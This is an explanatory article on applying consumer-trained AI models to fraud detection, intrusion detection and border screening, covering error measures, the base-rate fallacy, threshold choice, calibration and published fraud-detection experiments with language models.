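# Using AI trained on consumer tasks for fraud detection, intrusion detection and border screening

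## What changes when a consumer model is given a security task?

Companies, researchers and public agencies have begun to try out everyday artificial intelligence (AI) models for detecting fraudulent payments, spotting intruders in computer networks and screening people who arrive at a border. These models were made for tasks such as chatting, translating, sorting photographs or checking the age of someone buying beer. A *consumer-trained model* is one whose training data and original purpose come from everyday or general use. A *purpose-built model* is trained from the start on labelled data from the security task itself, such as card payments that a bank has marked as honest or fraudulent.

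Mistakes in consumer tasks usually do little harm. If a shopping assistant recommends a charger that doesn't fit, the customer can return it. But if a bank's software wrongly flags the payment as fraud, the customer may have to go without a card until someone fixes the error. In an asylum case, a translation error that a tourist would hardly notice can lead a court to deny the claim. Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023) describes a Pashto-speaking refugee who told her interviewers that she had gone through an event alone. A US court denied her claim because her written statement seemed to mention companions. In 2020 Uma Mirkhail, a crisis translator, reviewed the papers and found that an automatic translation tool had changed "I" to "we".

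### Three routes into security work

Most language models begin with *pre-training*, in which a developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts text well. *Fine-tuning* continues the adjustment on a much smaller set of examples from one task. In *prompting*, the user writes an instruction and the model answers without any change to its parameters. A prompt can also contain solved examples, such as past payments labeled with the correct verdict, a technique called in-context learning.

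The easiest way to use a general model for security work is to write a prompt for it without training it further. The US Department of Homeland Security, whose agencies include immigration enforcement, does this to process incoming tips. According to FedScoop, a news site on federal technology, the department's inventory of AI uses lists a tool from the data company Palantir that reviews and categorises them. The tool uses commercially available language models that nobody has trained on agency data.

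A user with its own records can adapt the general model instead. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning of Large Language Models for Interpretable Credit Card Fraud Detection*, fine-tuned small open Qwen3 models on 4,900 online orders from a Chinese payment company. The model wrote several answers for each order, and training made it more likely to produce those whose verdict matched the bank's label. Tan, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding Structured Financial Data with LLMs*, did not change the model's parameters. For every new payment, their system looks up the 20 most similar past payments and adds them, with their outcomes, to the prompt. In the military domain, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, describe AI companies fine-tuning commercial models on military data without the tests of fitness traditionally required in safety-critical fields.

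An agency may also use a finished consumer product for a security task. In 2019 ProPublica's *Google Says Google Translate Can’t Replace Human Translators* made public an internal manual from US Citizenship and Immigration Services. The manual described free online translation as "the most efficient approach" for officers checking refugees' social media posts, and gave step-by-step instructions for Google Translate. Google's own advice was that the service is not "intended to replace human translators". The manual covered only people joining a spouse or parent who already had refugee status, and the agency said that social media information would not by itself be a ground for refusal. Official use of machine translation has continued. FedScoop reports that Immigration and Customs Enforcement now lists a real-time translation service, developed with Microsoft Azure, as deployed.

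Britain plans a similar move with facial age estimation, software that converts a photograph of a face into numbers and returns an estimated age (Jha, *Classified Before Heard*, 2026). Shops and bars use it on their customers, and the Home Office wants to use it on asylum seekers from 2027, according to Human Rights Watch's *The UK’s Discriminatory AI Experiment on Child Refugees* (2026). The finance industry calls such reuse "model overreach" when nobody has validated the tool for the new job. *Model Overreach / Expanded Use*, an entry in the risk catalogue of FINOS, an open-source foundation for finance, gives the example of a model tuned to draft marketing emails that staff then use for legal advice.

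We can learn little about one route from a result for another, even when the underlying model is the same. In the test by Lin and colleagues, Qwen3-8B caught 84% of frauds but also flagged 79% of honest orders when prompted without fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, it caught 43% of frauds and flagged 10% of honest orders. Quoting either pair of figures without saying whether the model was fine-tuned would be misleading.

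### Counting the errors

The same test also illustrates the measures of error. The test set held 5,000 orders from the first half of 2024, 480 of which the issuing banks had labelled fraudulent. One of the models tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general model that Anthropic released in 2025. The researchers gave it the order details and told it to weigh signs of risk against signs of trust, give its reasons and end with a verdict. They left extended reasoning off because it takes too long for a payment system. Anthropic has released stronger models since, so the counts, which are calculated from the published rates, illustrate the measures better than they describe today's systems.

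| | Fraudulent orders | Honest orders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the order | 148 | 1,341 | 1,489 |
| Model clears the order | 332 | 3,179 | 3,511 |
| Total | 480 | 4,520 | 5,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are fraud, here 480 of 5,000, or 9.6%. A *false positive* is a harmless case that the system flags. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that the system flags, here 1,341 of 4,520 honest orders, or 29.7%. *Recall* is the share of fraud cases that the system flags, 148 of 480, or 30.8%. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are fraud, 148 of 1,489, or 9.9%.

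Recall is the share of all fraud that the model catches, so a bank uses it to see how much fraud slips through. A customer with a blocked order cares more about precision, the share of flagged orders that are fraudulent. Here, nine flags in ten were wrong. The model's precision was also close to the base rate, since 148 of the 1,489 orders it flagged were fraudulent, and a random sample of the same size would have contained about 143 frauds.

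Plain accuracy hides all this. The model was right about 66.5% of the orders, which sounds tolerable until one notices that a rule of never flagging anything would have been right about 90.4%. Researchers therefore often report *F1*, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays low if either of the two is low. In terms of the table,

F1 = 2 × 148 / (2 × 148 + 1,341 + 332) = 0.15.

F1 gives equal weight to a wrongly flagged order and a missed fraud. Lin and colleagues chose it because they judged that blocked sales hurt merchants about as much as missed fraud hurts banks. That may be fair to merchants and banks, but a border agency that uses F1 also gives its two kinds of error equal weight, even if one is worse. In age estimation, a false positive is a child judged to be an adult. The Week's *The UK’s AI experiment on children seeking asylum* points out that such a child loses legal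 protections, while the opposite error puts an adult into a system designed for minors.

Many systems give each case a score and flag those above a *threshold*. Tan and colleagues had their models rate each payment from 1 to 5 and treated 4 and 5 as fraud. If they had also flagged the 3s, recall and the number of false positives would each have risen or stayed the same. A recall figure is almost meaningless without the false positive rate at the same threshold, since a system that flags every case has perfect recall.

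### The case for transfer

Purpose-built models need labelled cases, and general models look best when these are scarce. *Semantics of Subterfuge* (2026) compared methods for detecting deception in writing on seven datasets. On one with only 121 texts, the general model GPT-4o, with four solved examples in its prompt, reached an F1 of 85% and matched or beat the researchers' fine-tuned models. This advantage disappeared with more data. On a set of genuine and fake reviews, a fine-tuned model reached 93%, against 60% for GPT-4o without examples, and fine-tuning did better on six of the seven datasets. These tests used prose, which suits language models, and results may well differ for payments.

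Speed also matters, because a prompt needs no training run and an agency can start using a finished product the same afternoon. Demand is high. US immigration officials carried out 11,740 social media screenings in the 2018 fiscal year, according to ProPublica. Tarjimly, a nonprofit that connects refugees with volunteer interpreters, saw requests for Afghan languages grow fourfold in 2022, according to Rest of World. The supply of human translators for Pashto and Dari does not grow that fast.

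Language models can also process text directly. Conventional fraud detectors work on numbers and categories, so engineers must convert everything else by hand or discard it, even though email addresses, product descriptions and the spelling of a consignee's name may all carry signs of fraud. A language model also gives its reasons in sentences, while a conventional model offers at best a ranking of the factors that mattered most overall. If the reasons are true, they are very useful to an analyst who must justify a blocked payment to an auditor.

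A fine-tuned model's explanations aren't always accurate. Lin and colleagues had a larger language model check the explanations of their fine-tuned models and fail any with even a minor factual error. The two smaller models passed more than 80% of the time. The largest, with 14 billion parameters, got better at spotting fraud, but its pass rate dropped by 46.7 percentage points. In one case it treated an email address as a warning sign because nobody had used it before, although the address had first been seen 1,960 days earlier. The automated judge also makes mistakes, but they are unlikely to explain a drop that large. Tan and colleagues likewise warn against reading their models' reasons as causal explanations.

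*On Large Language Models in National Security Applications* (2024) argues more broadly that nearly every civilian activity has a counterpart in national security, so a model developed for one may extend to the other. Summarising a news article, for example, is much like summarising an intelligence report. But the paper makes the extension conditional on "domain-specific modification" and adds that the setting leaves little margin for error. Its argument therefore supports using general models only after they have been adapted.

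### Five differences

Much of the trouble comes from *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it processes in use. This happens when translation systems are used on refugees' posts, which are informal. David Guy Brizan, who researches language processing at the University of San Francisco, told ProPublica that these systems typically learn from texts that people have already translated, such as official United Nations documents, which tend to be formal. When the reporters had language professors test casual tweets, Google Translate turned an Urdu sentence about being spanked a lot and loved a lot by one's parents into "The beating is too big and the love is too windy."

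Shift also affects everyday uses, but five features of security work make it more likely, harder to notice or more harmful.

The cases a security model must detect are usually rare. Tan and colleagues note that frauds may make up less than 1% of transactions, and one of their test samples, drawn from simulated payments, held 13 frauds among 8,000. With so few, detecting or missing one fraud changes the measured recall by almost eight percentage points. Rarity also distorts training. A model rewarded for each correct verdict can do very well by labeling everything honest, so Lin and colleagues trained on a nearly even mix of honest and fraudulent orders and tested on an imbalanced one.

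A model used for security faces people who deliberately try to evade it. Translation tools also have to keep up with new slang, but people don't invent slang to evade them. Fraudsters change their methods because a detector has begun to catch them, so older labelled cases lose value fastest for the types of fraud the detector caught. Purpose-built models share this weakness and need frequent retraining. A widely available commercial model has a further weakness, because an adversary can study the same model that the agency has built on. Khlaaf and colleagues emphasize this point for military uses.

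Security data can look different from the web text and photographs people choose to put online, which general models learn from. A payment record, for example, is mostly numbers and codes. Tan and colleagues gave the open model GPT-OSS-20B a fraudulent card payment of about $12. Prompted without past cases, it rated the payment 2 out of 5, citing the small amount and ordinary Gmail address as reassuring. When the prompt included similar past payments, it rated the same payment 4, because in that dataset most small credit payments from Gmail users with a high value in a field labelled only "C1" had turned out to be fraud. The associations the model had learned in pre-training were misleading for this payment. The dataset hides what its fields mean, and real field names might have helped. Photographs taken at a border also differ from those people choose to put online, since the people in them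 may be exhausted or malnourished after the journey. The Helen Bamber Foundation, a human rights charity quoted in Biometric Update's *UK migrant age assessment errors intensify debate over biometric age estimation*, objects that AI age estimates fail to account for this.

An agency learns the true outcome of a security decision late or never, whereas a shopper knows within days whether a charger fits. British immigration officials, working by eye and without AI, judged 1,885 asylum seekers to be adults in the second half of 2025. By the time of Biometric Update's report, later assessments had found 326 of them to be children, and another 377 were still waiting for a decision. Those assessments are also judgements, made by social workers, and Britain's borders inspector, quoted in LBC's *AI face-scanning tool to check age of asylum seekers*, wrote that no "foolproof 'test' of chronological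 age" exists. An agency in this position cannot fully measure its error rate, with or without software, and has few reliable labels for correcting a model.

The person being judged also cannot opt out. A customer who dislikes the age check at a bar can show a driving licence or drink somewhere else, but a refugee has no other border agency to try and may never learn that a translation program misread her posts. Refugees whom the United States rejects can ask for a review, but advocates told ProPublica that applicants typically learn little about the reasons and have to guess what to contest. OpenAI forbids its users to automate high-stakes actions without human review in areas that include migration, law enforcement and financial activities, but that rule is between OpenAI and its customers, and the refugee is not a party to it.

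## Why can an accurate detector be wrong about most of the people it flags?

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 screened online orders, nine in ten of its flags were wrong because the model could barely tell fraudulent orders from honest ones. A much better detector can be wrong in the same share of its flags if the cases it looks for are rare, because wrongly flagging even a tiny share of the many harmless cases can produce more false flags than correct ones.

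### How precision depends on the base rate

Suppose a system checks N cases and the base rate is b. There are then bN real cases and (1 − b)N harmless ones. A system with recall r flags rbN of the real cases. If its false positive rate is f, it also flags f(1 − b)N harmless cases. In the formula for precision, N cancels out:

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

If a bank handles a million payments, 1,000 of them fraudulent, a detector with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.5% will flag 800 frauds and 4,995 of the 999,000 honest payments. Its precision is 800 / 5,795, or about 14%, even though it classifies about 99.5% of all payments correctly. The table shows how the same detector would do at other base rates.

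| Base rate | Precision | False flags per true flag |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.4% | 0.006 |
| 10% | 94.7% | 0.06 |
| 1% | 61.8% | 0.6 |
| 0.1% | 13.8% | 6.2 |
| 0.01% | 1.6% | 62 |

Base rates can be far lower in border screening. Suppose that the police want 100 of 10 million travellers, and that a system has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, a fifth of the bank's. It flags 90 wanted travellers and about 10,000 others, so fewer than 1% of the people it flags are wanted. Even if it caught all 100, its precision would be only about 1%. With recall at 90%, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 111,000 for half of the flagged travellers to be wanted.

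### Balanced test sets

Researchers often test a detector on equal numbers of real and harmless cases, because a realistic sample may contain too few real ones to measure recall well. This works for recall and the false positive rate, since each depends on only one of the two groups. But the precision measured on such a set, which would be 99% for the bank's detector, applies only where half of all cases are real.

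The *base-rate fallacy* is the mistake of interpreting a detector's results without considering how rare the real cases are. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found the fallacy in 10% of them. They also surveyed the papers' authors, and 77% of the 49 who replied agreed that it is frequent in the field.

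A detector's precision on a consumer task can overstate its precision on a security task, where real cases may be much rarer. The spam filter in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), built on the language model BERT, caught 98.66% of spam on a balanced test set and wrongly flagged 0.82% of legitimate messages, giving a precision of 99.18%. With the same error rates, its precision would be 86% if 5% of messages were spam, which is still useful, but only about 11% on a security task with one real case in 1,000.

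In *Prevalence Determines Precision*, Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) measured this effect on financial data. Their detector scans the price of US stock futures for sudden moves and treats each as a sign of an economic announcement. They ran it on three sets of dates and checked its output against official records. On the dates of Federal Reserve meetings, all of which had an announcement, its precision was 100%. On the first Fridays of the month, 82% of which had one, it was 91%. On a wider range of business days, about 10% of which had one, it was 18%. Averaging the results for the meetings and the Fridays would have given an estimate of 95.5% for this wider range, whereas the formula predicted 17.7%.

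The detector was poor, with a false positive rate of about 36%. Nobody could have learned this from the Federal Reserve dates, because none of them were harmless cases.

The formula works only if r and f are right for the new setting, and these rates can change too. In Huang and colleagues' data, recall was 90% on the Federal Reserve dates and about 66% on the wider range. The prediction succeeded partly because they used the recall measured on each set. Arp and colleagues found a similar problem with a purpose-built detector of malicious Android apps. Its recall was 96% when the harmless apps came from Google's store and the malicious ones from Chinese stores. When both kinds came from Google's store, recall fell to 85%, because the detector had partly learned to tell the stores apart. An agency that adopts a consumer-trained model therefore has to measure both rates again on its own cases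 before it can estimate precision.

### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Security researchers have known about this problem for decades. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a network with a few dozen computers, a couple of dozen users and one security officer. He assumed that each day the computers produce 1,000,000 log records and two attempted intrusions affect 10 records each. The base rate is then 20 in 1,000,000, or 0.002%.

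Even a detector with perfect recall would need a false positive rate as low as one in 100,000 for 66% of its alarms to be real. At the same false positive rate but with 70% recall, which Axelsson considered more realistic, 58% would be real. At a false positive rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real, even with perfect recall. Because his detector judges records in groups of ten, this means about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector's usefulness depends more on how rarely it raises false alarms than on how well it recognises attacks.

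One officer could probably look into 100 alarms a day, but Axelsson worried that the officer would learn to ignore them. He believed that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false, but his evidence came from places such as power stations and paper mills, because nobody had run experiments on this in network security.

He compared his requirement with published tests. Several detectors had false positive rates between 10 and 1,000 times too high. All the detectors he classed as anomaly detection, which flags whatever is unusual, were among the worst. Some detectors that look for known attack patterns came close to meeting his requirement. These were all older intrusion detection systems, so their results are weak evidence about today's language models, but the arithmetic applies to any detector.

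Axelsson called his base rates subjective, and they also depend on what counts as one case. If the detector classified each user's whole day instead of ten records, two intrusions among a couple of dozen users could mean a base rate of around 8%. Precision could then be much higher, but the officer would have to search a whole day of records after each alarm.

### Choosing a threshold

The best threshold depends on what each error costs. Let p be the probability that a case is real, C<sub>F</sub> the cost of a false positive and C<sub>M</sub> the cost of a miss, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the case is a mistake only if it is harmless, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − p)C<sub>F</sub>. The expected cost of clearing it is pC<sub>M</sub>. Flagging is cheaper when (1 − p)C<sub>F</sub> < pC<sub>M</sub>, which rearranges to

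p > C<sub>F</sub> / (C<sub>F</sub> + C<sub>M</sub>).

A confidence threshold that suits a consumer product can be wrong for police work. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's image recognition service, Rekognition, at its default threshold of 80% to compare members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. It got 28 false matches, according to extracts from Amazon's reply in *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2018). In *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (Route Fifty, 2018), an Amazon spokesperson said that 80% is acceptable for "photos of hot dogs, chairs, animals", but that police should use at least 95%. Amazon soon raised its advice to 99%. GeekWire reported that Amazon said it had repeated the test at 99% against 850,000 faces and found no false matches.

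If Rekognition's scores were true probabilities, a threshold of 80% would suit a use in which a false match does four times as much harm as a miss. Suppose a photo app has 1,000 possible matches, each with an 85% chance of being correct, and a wrong name on a picture does 4 units of harm while a missing name does 1. Accepting all the matches would do 150 × 4 = 600 units of harm and rejecting them would do 850, so the app should accept them. Now suppose police use the same matches, and a false one does 99 units of harm because it can lead to an arrest. Accepting them would do 14,850 units of harm and rejecting them would still do 850, so the police should reject them and use a threshold of 99%.

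In fraud detection, the consumer threshold may be too high. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, points out that it can be rational to refuse a large card payment even if it is probably honest. In his example, refusing an honest payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, while refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount, and approving an honest one earns 2% of it. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $50 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 23%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%.

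A vendor's advice on thresholds also has no effect if its customer doesn't use one. *About-Face*, published by the US watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), describes a system that Amazon developed with the police in Washington County, Oregon. The system listed the most likely matches for a face, however low their scores.

### Calibration

The cost formula needs p to be a true probability, but many scores aren't. A model is *calibrated* if 80% of the cases it scores at 80% are real, and the same holds for every other score. An expert told BuzzFeed News that Rekognition's confidence scores were inherently meaningless because they are specific to the model that produces them. A threshold's description also doesn't show how strict it is. Huang and colleagues simulated two detectors whose thresholds both sounded strict, but one falsely flagged 36% of the empty cases and the other 0.27%.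 With a base rate of 2%, their precision was 5% and 88%, respectively.

A badly calibrated model can still rank cases well. Elkan notes that naive Bayes classifiers, a simple type of statistical model, tend to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1 but usually rank cases correctly. He recommends finding their threshold by experiment. The same applies to the 1-to-5 ratings that Tan and colleagues obtained from language models. Before a bank can use costs to set a threshold on such ratings, it has to count how many of the payments rated 4, for example, were fraudulent.

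A change in the base rate also makes a calibrated model's scores wrong. Suppose a bank trains a model on equal numbers of frauds and honest payments, and 100 payments get a score of 90%. If the model is calibrated, 90 of them are frauds and 10 are honest. But in real use there may be 999 honest payments for every fraud. For every 90 frauds with this score there would be 10 × 999 = 9,990 honest payments, so the true probability of fraud would be about 0.9%. Elkan proves a general formula for this correction. It assumes that frauds and honest payments each look the same as they did in training and only their proportions have changed, so it doesn't correct for other kinds of distribution shift.

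Base rates and costs can also offset each other. The best classifier depends only on the ratio of bC<sub>M</sub> to (1 − b)C<sub>F</sub>, where b is the fraction of payments that are fraudulent, C<sub>M</sub> is the cost of missing a fraud and C<sub>F</sub> is the cost of a false alarm (Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra, 2010). If frauds become about half as common but each one costs twice as much to miss, the bank should keep flagging the same payments.

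### Would a second check solve the problem?

People often reply that an agency need not act on a single flag. Suppose the border agency runs a second check, with the same 90% recall and 0.1% false positive rate, on everyone its system flags. If the errors of the two checks are independent, the second check flags 81 of the 90 wanted persons and about 10 of the 10,000 others. Precision rises from under 1% to 89%, but the agency now misses 19 wanted persons instead of 10.

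The errors of two checks are often correlated. A traveller who looks like a wanted person will probably also match that person in a second face recognition program, especially if both programs use the same old photograph. If the second check repeats half of the first check's false positives, 5,000 harmless travellers remain and precision is only 1.6%. The agency therefore needs to know the second check's false positive rate among harmless people whom the first check has flagged, because a rate measured on ordinary travellers could be far too low. Human reviewers who can see the program's result may also be influenced by it.

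If an agency stops everyone flagged by either of two checks, it catches 99 wanted persons but also stops about 20,000 others. More elaborate combinations can also increase false positives. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) tested a system that combines several detectors of AI-generated images. When 1% of images are AI-generated, the combined system has a precision of 13%, compared with 57% for one of its detectors alone, because its false positive rate is 9.4 times as high.

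*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting before responding to alarms, because acting on every alarm is costly and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. Waiting helps if later alarms about the same user provide new evidence, but an intruder may do damage in the meantime.

### When low precision is acceptable

Low precision can be acceptable when a false alarm does much less harm than a miss. In the border example, the agency stops about 10,000 harmless travellers to find 90 wanted persons. This is worthwhile if missing a wanted person does more than about 111 times as much harm as stopping a harmless traveller. If an officer only rechecks each flagged traveller's passport for one minute, the harmless travellers lose about 167 hours in total, which seems acceptable. If each of them spends a night in detention, the result is about 10,000 nights of wrongful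 detention, which is much harder to justify. A full calculation would also account for the staff time needed to review the flags and whether some groups receive more of the false ones.

The European Union already accepts low precision in air passenger screening. Airlines send booking data to national units, which automatically compare them with databases and preset criteria. In a 2022 judgment, the EU's Court of Justice noted that staff review had found at least five in six of the people identified this way in 2018 and 2019 to be wrong matches. In 2019 the system flagged 0.59% of passengers for further examination, and the units passed on 0.11% of passengers to the authorities, according to European Commission figures quoted in a letter from the EDPB, the EU's data protection board. At those rates, 59,000 of every 10 million passengers would be flagged and 11,000 passed on. This screening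 uses databases and preset criteria, so we can't infer from its results how precise a consumer-trained model would be.

The Court nevertheless found the system appropriate for fighting terrorism and serious crime, since it had already helped identify passengers who posed a risk. It added that the system's appropriateness depends essentially on staff checking the matches properly. But the Court didn't say how many false positives would make such a system disproportionate (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

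## Can general language models detect fraud?

Without adaptation, general language models do little better than guessing when they look for fraud in payment records. Giving them similar past payments or fine-tuning them helps a great deal, but when Tan and colleagues compared them with purpose-built models, one of the purpose-built models performed best on every dataset. General models do better on scam messages, where the wording contains evidence, although their false positive rates vary widely between tests.

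### Turning a payment into text

A bank stores each payment as a row of fields, such as the amount, the card type and the time. A program has to write the row out as text before a language model can judge the payment. Tan and colleagues turned fields with meaningful names into sentences about, for example, the client's credit limit and number of cards. They listed the names and values when the names were anonymised, as in "C13: 0.000, card2: 130.000".

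Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. This suits prose better than numbers. Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues point out in *PRAGMA* (2026) that tokenizing a number breaks it into fragments of digits and loses its size and its order relative to other numbers. For example, a model might receive 1250 as "12" and "50" and have to work out that this is more than 980. Each field name also takes up several tokens, so a long payment history becomes a very long text.

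Real payments can have hundreds or thousands of fields. A prompt with all of them may be too long for the model, and most of the fields contain little information about fraud. Fraud is also rare, and its signs differ between banks, products and regions. Lin and colleagues give the example of an order with a distance of 500 km. A general model may detect the distance but can't determine whether it is unusual for that kind of merchant.

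### Prompting without past cases

Tan and colleagues at Ohio State University and the cryptocurrency company Coinbase used four public datasets. They drew 8,000 payments from each for testing and 2,000 for choosing settings, and kept the rest as a pool of labelled past cases.

| Dataset | Payments | Fields | Fraud rate | Frauds in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCF | Real, European cards, 2013 | 30 | 0.17% | about 14 |
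| ccFraud | Simulated | 7 | 6.0% | about 480 |
| IEEE-CIS | Real | 393 | 3.5% | about 280 |
| PaySim | Simulated mobile money | 8 | 0.13% | 13 |

The approximate counts are calculated from the fraud rates. The CCF and PaySim results are each based on only about a dozen frauds, and PaySim's documentation warns that some of its balance fields can reveal which transactions are fraudulent. IEEE-CIS is the most informative of the four because it's the only one with both real payments and a few hundred frauds.

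Banks often have to keep payment data in-house, so the researchers chose six models that anyone can download and run. The models came from Alibaba's Qwen3, Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS families and had between 12 and 120 billion parameters. The researchers compared them with three purpose-built models, which they trained on the labelled pool. Two of these, random forest and XGBoost, combine many decision trees, each of which applies a series of tests to the fields. The third, TabM, is a neural network designed for tables.

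When the prompt contained only the new payment, the language models performed close to random guessing. The study measured the correlation between each model's verdicts and the true labels, which is 0 for random verdicts and 1 for perfect ones. It was between −0.05 and 0.09 across the six language models and four datasets, and between 0.50 and 0.92 for the purpose-built models.

Gemma 3-27B caught 99% of the frauds in ccFraud by flagging at least 90% of the payments. Only 6% of the flagged payments were fraudulent, the same rate as in the dataset as a whole. The same model caught 5% of the frauds in IEEE-CIS. Qwen3-Next-80B caught every fraud in PaySim by flagging nearly all 8,000 payments. Anonymised field names can't fully explain these failures, because the field names in ccFraud and PaySim are readable.

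### Adding similar past payments

The researchers' remedy starts with training a purpose-built model, a quick random forest, on the labelled pool. They use it to rank the fields by how much each helps predict fraud, then keep the top ten. For ccFraud and PaySim, which have fewer than ten fields, they keep them all. They then put the numeric fields on a common scale by subtracting each field's average and dividing by its standard deviation.

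When a new payment arrives, the system looks for past payments in the same categories. It starts with the most important category, for example the card type, and keeps only the past payments with the same value. It then adds the next category, and so on, but stops before no payments are left. Among those that remain, it ranks payments by the *cosine similarity* of their numeric fields,

s(x, q) = z(x) · z(q) / (‖z(x)‖ ‖z(q)‖),

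where z(q) is the list of scaled numbers for the new payment and z(x) the list for a past one. This measure compares the direction in which two payments differ from the average, but not how far they differ. A past payment twice as far from the average in every field would still count as a perfect match.

Finally, the system adds the 20 most similar payments and their outcomes to the prompt and asks for a rating from 1 to 5. The table gives the F1 of each language model before and after this change.

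| Model | CCF | ccFraud | IEEE-CIS | PaySim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.00 → 0.31 | 0.14 → 0.48 | 0.04 → 0.62 | 0.00 → 0.11 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.01 → 0.08 | 0.12 → 0.48 | 0.08 → 0.35 | 0.00 → 0.09 |
| Gemma 3-12B | 0.00 → 0.79 | 0.13 → 0.59 | 0.01 → 0.59 | 0.00 → 0.71 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 0.00 → 0.79 | 0.12 → 0.55 | 0.03 → 0.64 | 0.00 → 0.73 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.02 → 0.24 | 0.12 → 0.51 | 0.03 → 0.61 | 0.00 → 0.17 |
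| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.01 → 0.44 | 0.14 → 0.53 | 0.04 → 0.66 | 0.00 → 0.25 |
| Random forest | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| XGBoost | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| TabM | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.92 |

Every language model improved on every dataset. On IEEE-CIS, five of the six overtook the random forest, but none reached XGBoost or TabM. The remaining gap is large in practice. The published rates imply that TabM caught about 213 of the 280 frauds in IEEE-CIS and wrongly flagged about 29 legitimate payments, while GPT-OSS-120B, the best language model on that dataset, caught about 190 and wrongly flagged about 107.

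It's also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the language model. Tan and colleagues found that Gemma 3 often based its judgments on the share of frauds among the retrieved payments. In PaySim, 11 of the 13 frauds had only fraudulent payments among their retrieved neighbours, and the other two had only honest ones. All six models caught 11 of the 13 frauds (85%), so the search effectively determined which frauds they caught. A simple vote among the 20 neighbours, without a language model, might do as well on such data, but Tan and colleagues didn't test this.

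The wording of the task also affected the results. When the researchers asked for a yes or no instead of a rating, Gemma 3-12B's F1 on CCF fell from 0.79 to 0.26, while Qwen3-14B's rose from 0.31 to 0.49.

The remedy also removes one of the main attractions of a general model, that it needs no labelled data. For IEEE-CIS, the system searched about 580,000 labelled payments, and a bank with that many can train XGBoost on them instead.

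Fine-tuning gave mixed results compared with retrieval. The researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the labelled pool and tested them without retrieved payments. On the simulated ccFraud data, F1 was higher than with retrieval for GPT-OSS-20B (0.61, up from 0.51) and Qwen3-14B (0.55, up from 0.48), but slightly lower for Gemma 3-12B. On IEEE-CIS, all three fine-tuned models did worse, with F1 scores of 0.40 to 0.52, compared with 0.59 to 0.62 with retrieval. Around 70% of the payments they flagged in that dataset were fraudulent, but they caught only 28% to 41% of the frauds.

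The comparison is imperfect because the fine-tuned models answered yes or no while the others gave ratings. The researchers also updated only a small set of added parameters and went through the data once, so more thorough fine-tuning might do better. They didn't compare the models with a bank's own production system, which could have far more data about each customer.

### Rewarding correct verdicts

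Lin and colleagues used a kind of fine-tuning called *reinforcement learning*, which strengthens the answers that earn a reward. The orders they studied contained more text than the payments above. Each record included the products, the delivery address, the location of the buyer's internet address, the number of days since the email address was first seen, and earlier orders that shared a card, email or phone number. Lin and colleagues call this raw data, but commercial services had already supplied much of it, including checks on whether the phone number matched the address.

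An answer earns one reward for a correct verdict and a smaller one, weighted 1 to 2.5, for following the required format. Training then compares each answer with the group of answers to the same order:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose the model writes four answers in the right format and only one has the correct verdict. The rewards are 3.5, 1, 1 and 1, so the correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6. Training makes the correct answer more likely and the others less likely. If all four answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that order. The bank's label is enough to calculate the reward, so nobody has to write example explanations for the model to copy.

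The training orders came from 2023 and the test orders from 2024, so the model couldn't learn from the test orders. The table shows some of the results, along with those from flagging every order.

| Model | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every order | 100% | 100% | 9.6% | 0.18 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 29.0% | 27.6% | 10.0% | 0.15 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 22.5% | 19.7% | 10.8% | 0.15 |
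| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 47.7% | 47.1% | 9.7% | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 37.1% | 33.9% | 10.4% | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 43.1% | 10.6% | 30.8% | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned | 46.0% | 12.7% | 27.8% | 0.35 |

The study tested eleven models without fine-tuning, some with hundreds of billions of parameters, and nine had a lower F1 than a rule of flagging every order. Lin and colleagues suggest that general models detect the relevant signals but don't weight them correctly for this company's data. This is plausible. The models flagged almost the same share of frauds as of honest orders, so a badly placed threshold alone wouldn't explain the results. A model that ranked orders well but had too low a threshold would still flag a much larger share of frauds than of honest orders.

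After fine-tuning, a model with 4 billion parameters did much better than any of the large commercial ones. But it still missed more than half of the frauds, and about seven in ten of its flags were wrong. The 9.6% base rate of fraud is high, so an even larger share of its flags would be wrong at a company with less fraud.

The researchers also tried giving the models a list of warning signs from the company's fraud experts and asking for short answers. With this prompt, fine-tuning raised F1 only to between 0.18 and 0.19. They conclude that a model needs freedom to explore and room to reason. But the prompt changed both at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered.

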